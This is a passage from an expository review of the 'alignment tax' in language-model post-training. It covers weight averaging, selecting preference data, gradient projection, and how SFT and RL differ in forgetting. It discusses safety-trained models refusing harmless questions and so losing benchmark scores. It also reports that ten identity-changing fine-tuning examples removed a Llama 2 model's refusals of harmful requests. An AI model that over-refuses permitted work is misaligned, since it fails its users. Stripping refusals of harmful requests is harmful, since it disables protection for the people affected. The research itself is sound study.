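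Preserving features does not guarantee performance, however. KTO and ORPO preserved the largest shares of features, yet the Llama model scored 6.31 after KTO. Many features that survived ORPO were weaker, which might have made them harder for the model to use. Sinha and colleagues didn't strengthen those features again to test this, and they chose which layers to study by how well each distinguished preferred from rejected answers. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models represent preferences than of what happens to reading or translation.

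### Averaging the old and new weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares many remedies on tests like the ones where InstructGPT lost points. The researchers first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, mainly by rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

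As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while scores for common-sense questions rose and then fell. The model was learning from its own answers throughout, so on-policy data alone did not prevent the loss.

The losses differed greatly between tasks. Across the remedies and settings that the researchers plotted, translation scores ranged from roughly 5 to 30 BLEU and reading scores from 11 to 18 F1, but common-sense accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points. The common-sense tests are multiple-choice, a format in which InstructGPT also lost little. Reading scores below 20 out of 100 suggest that many answers had the wrong form, so some of the recovery on these tests may come from shorter answers rather than better reading.

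Several of the remedies limit how far the model can move. One simply stops training early, and others penalise changes to the weights or to the output probabilities. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices. All of these reduced the loss, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from weight averaging, which needs no further training. With $\theta_0$ for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the averaged model is

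$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

For example, if a weight was 0.10 before RLHF and 0.30 after, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 sets it to 0.20. Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 produces models between the old and the new. At a given reward, these models generally kept more of the old performance than models trained with the other remedies.

The researchers also tried replay, which mixes ordinary text into the training, as PPO-ptx does. An earlier version of the paper describes adding up to four times as much ordinary text as RLHF data. Averaging still did better than replay on translation and on one of the other two groups of tests, though the paper is inconsistent about which. The replayed text was only about 0.03 percent of the size of OpenLLaMA's original training data, so it may have contained few examples of some skills. A stronger KL penalty in PPO helped a little, but much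 less than averaging, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT.

Why should an average of two models work better than either extreme? The proposed explanation treats a model as a collection of features, each of which fails with probability $p$. If the two models rely on different features for similar tasks, the averaged model can use both sets, and they are less likely to fail together. When each model has $n$ features and they share $n_o$ of them, the theory puts the advantage of averaging for similar tasks over unrelated ones at

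$$F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p\!\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big)$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. With 20 features each and none in common, the first bracket is about $6.3(1-p)$ and the second about $4.5(1-p)$, so averaging helps. If the models share all 20 features, the brackets are equal and the advantage disappears.

The formula comes from a simple one-layer classifier, but it suggests a test on real models. The lowest layers of a language model handle basic features of words that most tasks need, so averaging should help most there. When the researchers averaged only the lowest 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reading score and the reward rose. They saw the same pattern in models trained with PPO and DPO. This result is better than a compromise between the old and new models, and it is hard to explain if raising the reward necessarily lowers reading scores.

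A refined version of the method gives different parts of the network different values of $\alpha$, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the same average. Dividing the network into three parts worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because too many adjustable values overfit the reward. The researchers also applied this version to two larger models that other developers had trained with DPO:

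| Model | Preferred answers | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The first column gives each model's win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4. All eight figures rose, but none by more than 1.5 points. Averaging takes so little compute that it is worth trying even for gains this small, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate the tax.

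### Which preference pairs do the damage

Some of the loss may come from a minority of the training data. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* looks for the harmful pairs by examining the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad m=m_w-m_l$$

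The difference $g_w-g_l$ gives the direction of the change, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets its strength. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so $m$ is zero and this factor is 0.5 for every pair. Even a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore changes the weights, although the model has little to learn from it. A pair that the model ranks very wrongly may also be harmful, because reversing a strong preference requires a large change. So the researchers expected the most forgetting from pairs in which the original model gave one answer a much higher probability per token than the other.

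They also expected harm from pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the average changes in log probability per token, and $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ the lengths of the two answers, then

$$m=\bar r\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)+(r_w-r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar\ell$ are the averages over the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.02. Then $m$ is 4, all of it from the first term. By the measure that DPO uses, the model has learned to favour the preferred answer, but it has only become more likely to write both.

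To test these ideas, the researchers gave each pair in Anthropic's preference data a risk score and sorted the pairs by score into five equal groups. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each group, starting from the version that already follows instructions. The table shows the average performance loss on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics. The gain is the increase in the share of new pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

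| Group | Loss, sorted by probability gap | Gain | Loss, sorted by length gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

The 20% of pairs with the largest probability gaps caused about four times as much loss as the next group and taught the model the least about people's preferences. The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Length gaps were also related to the loss, but less consistently. A third score, the overlap in vocabulary between a pair and the general tests, had no clear relation to the loss but did predict the gain, which was 3.80 points for the pairs least like the tests and 1.67 for those most like them.

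The researchers combined the three scores and trained on only the safest 5 percent of the data. For harmlessness training, these were the results:

| Training data | Llama: loss | Llama: gain | Qwen: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5 percent | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5 percent | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

With Llama, training on a random 5 percent of the pairs removed almost as much of the performance loss as careful selection did. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on less data, and selection mainly increased the gain. With Qwen, selection removed a good part of the remaining loss. Since the random sample also kept most of Llama's gain, much of the damage from the full dataset seems to come from continuing to train after the model has learned most of what it can from the pairs. The gain measures how a model ranks existing answers, so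 it doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers the model writes.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Sun and colleagues tried to keep all the training data and change only how the model learns from it. Their theory, described earlier, treats the loss as a conflict between the weight changes that safety training makes and those that older skills depend on. To find the conflict, they compute gradients on a small set of general examples, such as 200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness. They then subtract from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

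$$\tilde g=g-U\,U^{\top}g$$

The columns of $U$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. For example, if $g$ is $(3,4)$ and the general gradient points along the first axis, then $\tilde g$ is $(0,4)$. The safety update keeps 80 percent of its length and no longer moves the model along that axis.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one after the other, and compared projection with weight averaging. These are some of the results for Llama. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and SimpleQA contains difficult factual questions with short answers.

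| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| SFT | 97.3 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 0.7 |
| SFT, averaged | 77.3 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 1.4 |
| SFT, projected | 94.8 | 60.3 | 70.9 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO, averaged | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO, projected | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 |

In one model, supervised safety training lowered the score for following exact instructions by 10 points, without preference data or reinforcement learning. In Qwen, the same training lowered it by 7 points, while DPO lowered it by only 1. The alignment tax can therefore occur without RLHF. Neither model got worse at GPQA's hard science questions after supervised safety training, so the tax doesn't affect every ability.

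Weight averaging was less successful here than in the OpenLLaMA experiments. After supervised fine-tuning, it recovered about two-thirds of the performance Llama had lost on IFEval, but lost about half of the improvement on StrongReject. Projection recovered only about a third of the lost performance, but kept nearly all of the safety improvement. After DPO, both methods recovered more than four-fifths of the lost performance, and projection lost about half as much safety as averaging did. Projection's gains suggest that conflict between gradients contributed to the drop in performance, since projection removes that conflict.

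The protection is fairly specific to the abilities the examples cover. In a DPO experiment with Qwen, general examples about helpfulness alone did little for SimpleQA. Examples about truthfulness alone recovered most of the loss on SimpleQA but lowered the IFEval score. Using both gave the best balance. To protect translation, a developer would probably need translation examples, and losses on tasks nobody thought of would remain. The directions to protect also change during training. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score was no better than with ordinary DPO, so they recomputed them every five steps. With supervised fine-tuning, projection made training take about 60 percent longer, but mixing in 10,000 general examples took longer still.

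### Refusals that look like lost ability

Safety training can also lower a model's score by making it refuse harmless questions. The score is the share of questions the model answers times the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test before safety training and gets 70 right. Afterwards, it refuses 15 and gets 60 right. That is about 71 percent of the 85 it answered, close to the 70 percent it got right before, so the refusals could explain the whole loss.

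This depends on which questions the model refused. If it refused mostly hard questions that it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen well above 70 percent, and the fact that it didn't would suggest a real loss. To check, one could ask the refused questions again in a form that discourages refusal, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Sun and colleagues mention poorly calibrated refusals as another possible cause of the alignment tax, but the scores they report don't separate refusals from wrong answers. Llama trained with LoRA, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO, scored 99.9 on StrongReject but only 10.3 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25 percent. A model that scores so far below chance has probably often failed to choose an option, either because it refused or because it ignored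 the required format. If so, the score barely measures how much science the model still knows.

The SimpleQA results fit a similar explanation. Projection raised Llama's score above its level before safety training, to around 3 percent. Mixing in general conversation data also raised it, to as much as 4 percent. Neither method is likely to have taught the model many new facts, so the score probably depends partly on how often the model attempts an answer. But the scores are all so low that a few dozen questions could account for the changes.

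Refusals are easy to switch on and off. Zheng and colleagues took a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in their test and fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant, after which it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99 percent. This doesn't prove that the original safety training had survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach any capable model to refuse. But it suggests a simple test for benchmark losses. If refusals are the cause, fine-tuning on a similarly small number of harmless questions with ordinary answers should restore most of the score. If the score stays low, preference training has probably changed something else.

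## Supervised and reinforcement training compared on the same tasks

In experiments that teach one model the same task by both methods, reinforcement learning usually damages the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. The main reason seems to be that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers. But most of these experiments reward answers that a program can check, so they don't directly explain why RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several tests more than SFT did.

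### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

An early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), did use a reward model trained on people's choices. It compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT with the same model after further training with PPO. For summarising, the training data were Reddit posts and the unfamiliar test inputs were news articles. For following instructions, the unfamiliar inputs were two sets: a mixture of requests from other datasets, and harder requests that each had several steps. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

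The RLHF model beat the SFT model on every test set, familiar or not. But on the news articles and the mixed requests, both models' scores fell by about the same amount from their scores on familiar data, so RLHF mostly kept a lead it already had. The RLHF model's score fell much less than the SFT model's only on the requests with several steps. RLHF also used more training data. For summarising, it started from the SFT model and added about 64,000 human comparisons to the 120,000 written summaries.

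The RLHF model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning but left variety in logical content about the same. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The reward model's scoring can't fully explain this similarity across posts, because the summaries it scored highest out of 16 SFT attempts were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so.

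When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the summaries got worse and less varied, although a stronger penalty would be expected to restore some variety by holding the model closer to the SFT model. Raters' preference for familiar phrasing may contribute to the loss of variety, but supervised training affects variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the supervised and reward-based stages have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished answers.

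### Cards and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could cope with a change of rules. After an initial round of SFT, they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B further with either PPO or more SFT, using equal compute. An automatic check provided the reward for PPO.

In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, while in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. These are the results under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved or of single navigation steps taken correctly:

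| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved scores on the card game by only 3 or 4 points, and much of the gap between the two methods comes from the large drop under SFT. RL did better when the pictures changed but the rules stayed the same. A model trained on routes in New York rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent in other cities after RL, but fell to 11.1 percent after SFT.

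RL still depended on SFT in these experiments. Without the first supervised round, the base model rambled so much that the checker could find no answer to reward, and every RL run failed. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model overtrained with SFT. RL helped more when the model had more chances during training to revise its answer after feedback from the checker. With ten rounds of checking, RL raised the score on the text card game under the new rule by 6 points, compared with half a point with one round.

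### Why the supervised models failed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the supervised models had stopped using the instructions. If every training prompt says that a jack counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still answer every training problem correctly.

The tests used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models trained on the commands up, down, left and right were then told to use 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their success rate fell to zero. In another version, the prompt asked for numbers but the game still accepted only the old words, and a Qwen model succeeded 93 percent of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but kept answering with the words it had been trained on.

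Two changes to the training data helped. The first used random words as commands in each example and explained them in the prompt. The second added reasoning before the answer in the demonstrations. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent. All training used a small grid with one box.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbers as commands | Large grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
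| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Training on varied commands solved the vocabulary problem, and including reasoning in the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles. These results are strong evidence that imitation can produce more than memorisation. They are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL, because the demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that had itself been trained with RL on the same tasks, and the RL runs used for comparison were sometimes poor. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43 percent of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles. RL did work for Llama in the card game with five cards, where it scored 37 percent, compared with 23 percent for the best supervised model.

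Stopping training too early can also make SFT look bad. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at both. Its score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval, which tests exact instructions. Repetition itself seems to help. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a GPQA-Diamond score of 59.9, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8.

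The solutions also had to be good. Training on a lower-quality set of mathematics solutions cut the same model's IFEval score to 52.8 and its programming score from 37.5 to 20.4. Weaker models gained little even from the good solutions, though they tended to copy their length. In the stronger models, resistance to harmful requests declined as reasoning improved. Ren and colleagues varied only the supervised training, so their results show that SFT on one subject can improve performance on others, but not whether RL would have done better.

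In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that earlier studies gave both methods the same prompts but not the same number of answers. In their RL runs on mathematics, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, while SFT normally uses one. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per prompt did worse than RL.

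With the supervised dataset enlarged to about 39,000 answers, as many as the RL run's correct answers, SFT came close to RL. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results, to match the full RL total, made SFT perform as well as RL. Imitating wrong answers may help because many of them contain sound steps. Training on the best mixture, with 90 percent of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from a larger one, did better than RL. SFT can therefore match RL, but this recipe requires running RL first to produce most of the demonstrations.

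Some of the gap that Hou and colleagues closed may have been due to answer format. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10 percent. The base model scored 9.2 percent and the RL model 45.7 percent. The model that imitated one answer per prompt from the larger model scored only 1.1 percent, so many of its answers probably contained no valid choice. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also emphasizes data in its study of vision-language models and proposes filtering the supervised examples.

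### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how well a model keeps its old abilities when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The supervised demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. For RL they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval and HumanEval.

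A training method can appear to preserve a model's earlier abilities only because it has taught the model little. To avoid misleading comparisons, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at equal accuracy on the new task. RL left scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged. SFT lowered them after training on each of the three new tasks, most sharply for mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on earlier tasks. A robot-control model showed the same difference between methods. Using a larger model didn't remove the problem, as SFT on the chemistry questions had a similar trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

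Next they looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the method. The best was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. It needs no data from the old tasks. Because hundreds of full RL runs on a language model would have cost too much, they examined it mainly in a small network that classified pictures of digits as even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothes. A curve based on this KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent, and changes in internal activations 52 to 55 percent. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent.

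Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit task to test why RL forgets less than SFT. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so there are many perfect solutions. They calculated the one closest to the original network and used it to write labels for SFT. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did. This suggests that RL does not inherently protect against forgetting, and that it forgets less because it tends to find a solution close to the original network.

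Why should it? Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, giving correct answer A with probability 0.30, B with 0.15 and C with 0.05. RL samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. In the simplest case, it keeps their proportions and removes the wrong answers, which gives 60, 30 and 10 percent. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\log\pi_0(\text{correct})$$

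The first term on the right is zero when the proportions stay the same, so no other perfect solution is closer. Here the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a contractor's demonstrations all give answer C, SFT also reaches perfect accuracy, but the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3.0.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect solution closest to the old model, but they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. The proof also measures closeness by the KL divergence from the new model to the old, while the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the old model to the new. In the digit experiment, the two divergences predicted forgetting almost equally well.

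RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the result. It trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes down the probability of wrong ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues taught the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Trains on its own current answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Yes | No | Low |
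| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

SimPO, a relative of DPO, learns from fixed pairs of answers. 1–0 REINFORCE in effect trains the model to imitate its own fresh answers when they are correct. The result points clearly to on-policy data as the reason for reduced forgetting, at least on this task. It also suggests that standard DPO should cause forgetting more like that of SFT than that of RL, which would fit the large losses Yuan found after DPO.

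The size of the gap is less certain. The supervised runs lasted only one or two passes through the data, and the mathematics demonstrations were long solutions from DeepSeek R1. Ren and colleagues found that scores on other tasks often dip at this stage and recover later. The experiment was too short to show whether a 3-billion-parameter model would recover or was too weak to do so.

### Forward and reverse KL

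In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on following exact instructions (IFEval), on general knowledge (MMLU) or on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The demonstrations were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the task learned and the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests (a negative loss is an improvement).

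| Model and task learned | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when Llama models learned IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparisons between answers learned less but still forgot little in most cases. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT but also lowered the model's score on the new task.

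Some of these losses are probably habits rather than erased abilities. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6 percent before training, 42.0 percent after RL on Countdown, and 0.0 percent after SFT. Two passes through 10,000 arithmetic puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about conversation. The model was more likely answering every request as if it were a puzzle.

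The result is surprising in one respect. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal model $\pi^*$, apart from a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi^*)$$

where $H(\pi^*)$ is the entropy of $\pi^*$, which training can't change. RLHF's objective, as derived earlier, minimises the reverse divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Forward KL averages over the ideal model's answers, so it heavily penalises a model for missing any of them. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers and penalises it for giving ones that the ideal model wouldn't. A model can therefore do fairly well on reverse KL by covering only some of the good answers. On this reasoning, RL should be the method that abandons old skills.

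Chen and colleagues explain this with bell curves. The ideal model has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A learner that is a single bell curve on the old peak has to leave it to reach the new one. Forward KL stretches the curve as it moves, while reverse KL shifts it with less stretching. By the time the curve covers 90 percent of the new peak, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, consistent with the usual expectation that forward KL forgets less.

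A learner with two peaks behaves differently. Reverse KL moves the spare peak to the new task and leaves the old peak almost unchanged. Forward KL also shifts weight from the old peak to cover the new data, and loses 0.12 of the old overlap. Language models have many separate skills, so the two-peak learner is probably the better comparison. But the forward-KL learner saw samples only from the new peak, so nothing in its data rewarded keeping the old one. Its forgetting therefore comes partly from missing data, which is also why mixing in old data helps.

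*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this result, showing that when the peaks are far apart, reverse KL puts only exponentially small pressure on an old peak that is already right. But when Chen and colleagues put the new task further from the learner's spare peak, reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

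Later tests of the KL rule have given mixed results. In two of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. RL had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the supervised runs, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that were learning new facts. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another, BioASQ. Each correlation used only six training runs, so neither result is firm.

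There is a good reason to expect exceptions, since the rule measures change on the new task and forgetting happens on the old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that uses the old task instead:

$$|\Delta\text{score}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. With scores between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 points. At 0.02 the bound is 100 points, which is already the largest possible loss. The paper concludes that a penalty on the new task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old ones.

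### Supervised training on the model's own answers

If on-policy data is what protects old skills, supervised training on such data should protect them too. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, then trained it to imitate the correct ones. The model matched or exceeded the approximate accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. This method takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step. Imitating answers saved from an RL run also reduced forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL.

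Training on correct answers that the model wrote only once, before training began, didn't work nearly as well. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after RL. This doesn't fit well with the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because the original model's correct answers are samples from the perfect solution closest to that model, yet the trained model's KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after RL. The model probably learned the particular wording of a few answers per prompt instead of the distribution they came from. Fresh answers would correct that drift because they reflect what the model currently tends to write.

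On-policy self-distillation goes a step further. It works like the on-policy distillation described earlier, but the teacher is a copy of the same model with extra information, such as feedback or a correct solution. The teacher's guidance on every token is far more detailed than a single mark for the whole answer. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that it can also cause unnecessary change. Let $p$ be the original model, $B$ the model that the teacher's guidance leads to, and $z$ the original share of correct answers. Compared with the closest model of equal accuracy, the extra divergence is

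$$z\,D_{\text{KL}}(p^+\,\|\,B^+)+(1-z)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p^-\,\|\,B^-)$$

where plus and minus signs mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct, and 80 percent of those are short. If the teacher prefers long ones and reverses the proportions, the extra divergence is about 0.42, even though accuracy gains nothing from it. The paper infers extra forgetting by assuming the KL rule, so this conclusion is only as reliable as the rule.

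### New ability or narrower sampling

Some researchers think RL helps a model keep old skills partly because it teaches the model little that is new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Their evidence came from measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RL-trained models scored higher than their base models with one attempt but lower with many.

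If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Its average chance of success is 26 percent with one attempt and about 96 percent with 128. If RL changes the two rates to 95 and 0 percent, the average rises to 47.5 percent with one attempt but falls to about 50 percent with 128.

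The failed runs without SFT support part of this view, because Chu and colleagues' model and Lin and colleagues' models had to produce some successes before RL could improve them. But a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts may have been lucky, and training it from a 2 percent success rate to a reliable one helps its users.

The narrowing does not seem inevitable. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL and found that models lost some solutions as they learned others. Retraining on earlier successful answers preserved more of the scores measured when models were allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. This suggests that part of the narrowing is forgetting within the task itself, which single-attempt scores can hide.

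### The conflict with InstructGPT

InstructGPT's results seem to contradict these findings. PPO is on-policy, yet at the largest size the PPO model scored below the SFT model on translation and on all three reading tests. The conflict is smaller in small models, where SFT lowered scores more than PPO did on SQuADv2, though not on translation. The newer papers also used different tests. Most of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are usually multiple-choice, a format in which InstructGPT lost little, and neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested translation or short answers copied from a passage. If they had, RL might have lowered those scores too.

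How much a model forgets could depend heavily on the kind of reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, many different answers are equally good, and RL can settle on those nearest to the original model. GRPO with an automatic check makes no change for a prompt once all the sampled answers are correct. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so there is nearly always a better answer to move towards, and only the KL penalty or the end of training stops the model. None of these comparisons of forgetting changed the type of reward while keeping everything else the same. The nearest evidence is the OpenLLaMA experiment described earlier, in which on-policy training with a reward model still lowered reading and translation scores.

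Existing results partly test the effect of training time. Benchmark scores fell during OpenAI's longer PPO-ptx runs, and Ren and colleagues showed that the effects of SFT can change direction as training continues. Which method looks better can therefore depend on when training stops. *RL's Razor* addresses this by comparing models at equal accuracy on the new task, but InstructGPT had no such accuracy target.

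How far a model moves during training is the most tested explanation for lost performance, but it can't fully account for InstructGPT's losses. If distance on the training prompts were decisive, the much stronger KL penalty that OpenAI tried should have prevented those losses, but it didn't. The bound in *RL Forgets!* supports the earlier explanation that the penalty didn't cover the tested tasks.

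The remaining possible cause is the choice of prompts. No experiment here varied the prompts alone. PPO-ptx, which adds pretraining text, comes closest, and the scores it restored are the best evidence that a narrow set of prompts caused much of the loss.

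## Tests on tasks and instructions not seen in training

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can both improve a model on tasks it was not trained on. The size of the improvement depends on how much the test differs from the training data, and researchers use "unseen" for both small and large differences.

### What counts as unseen

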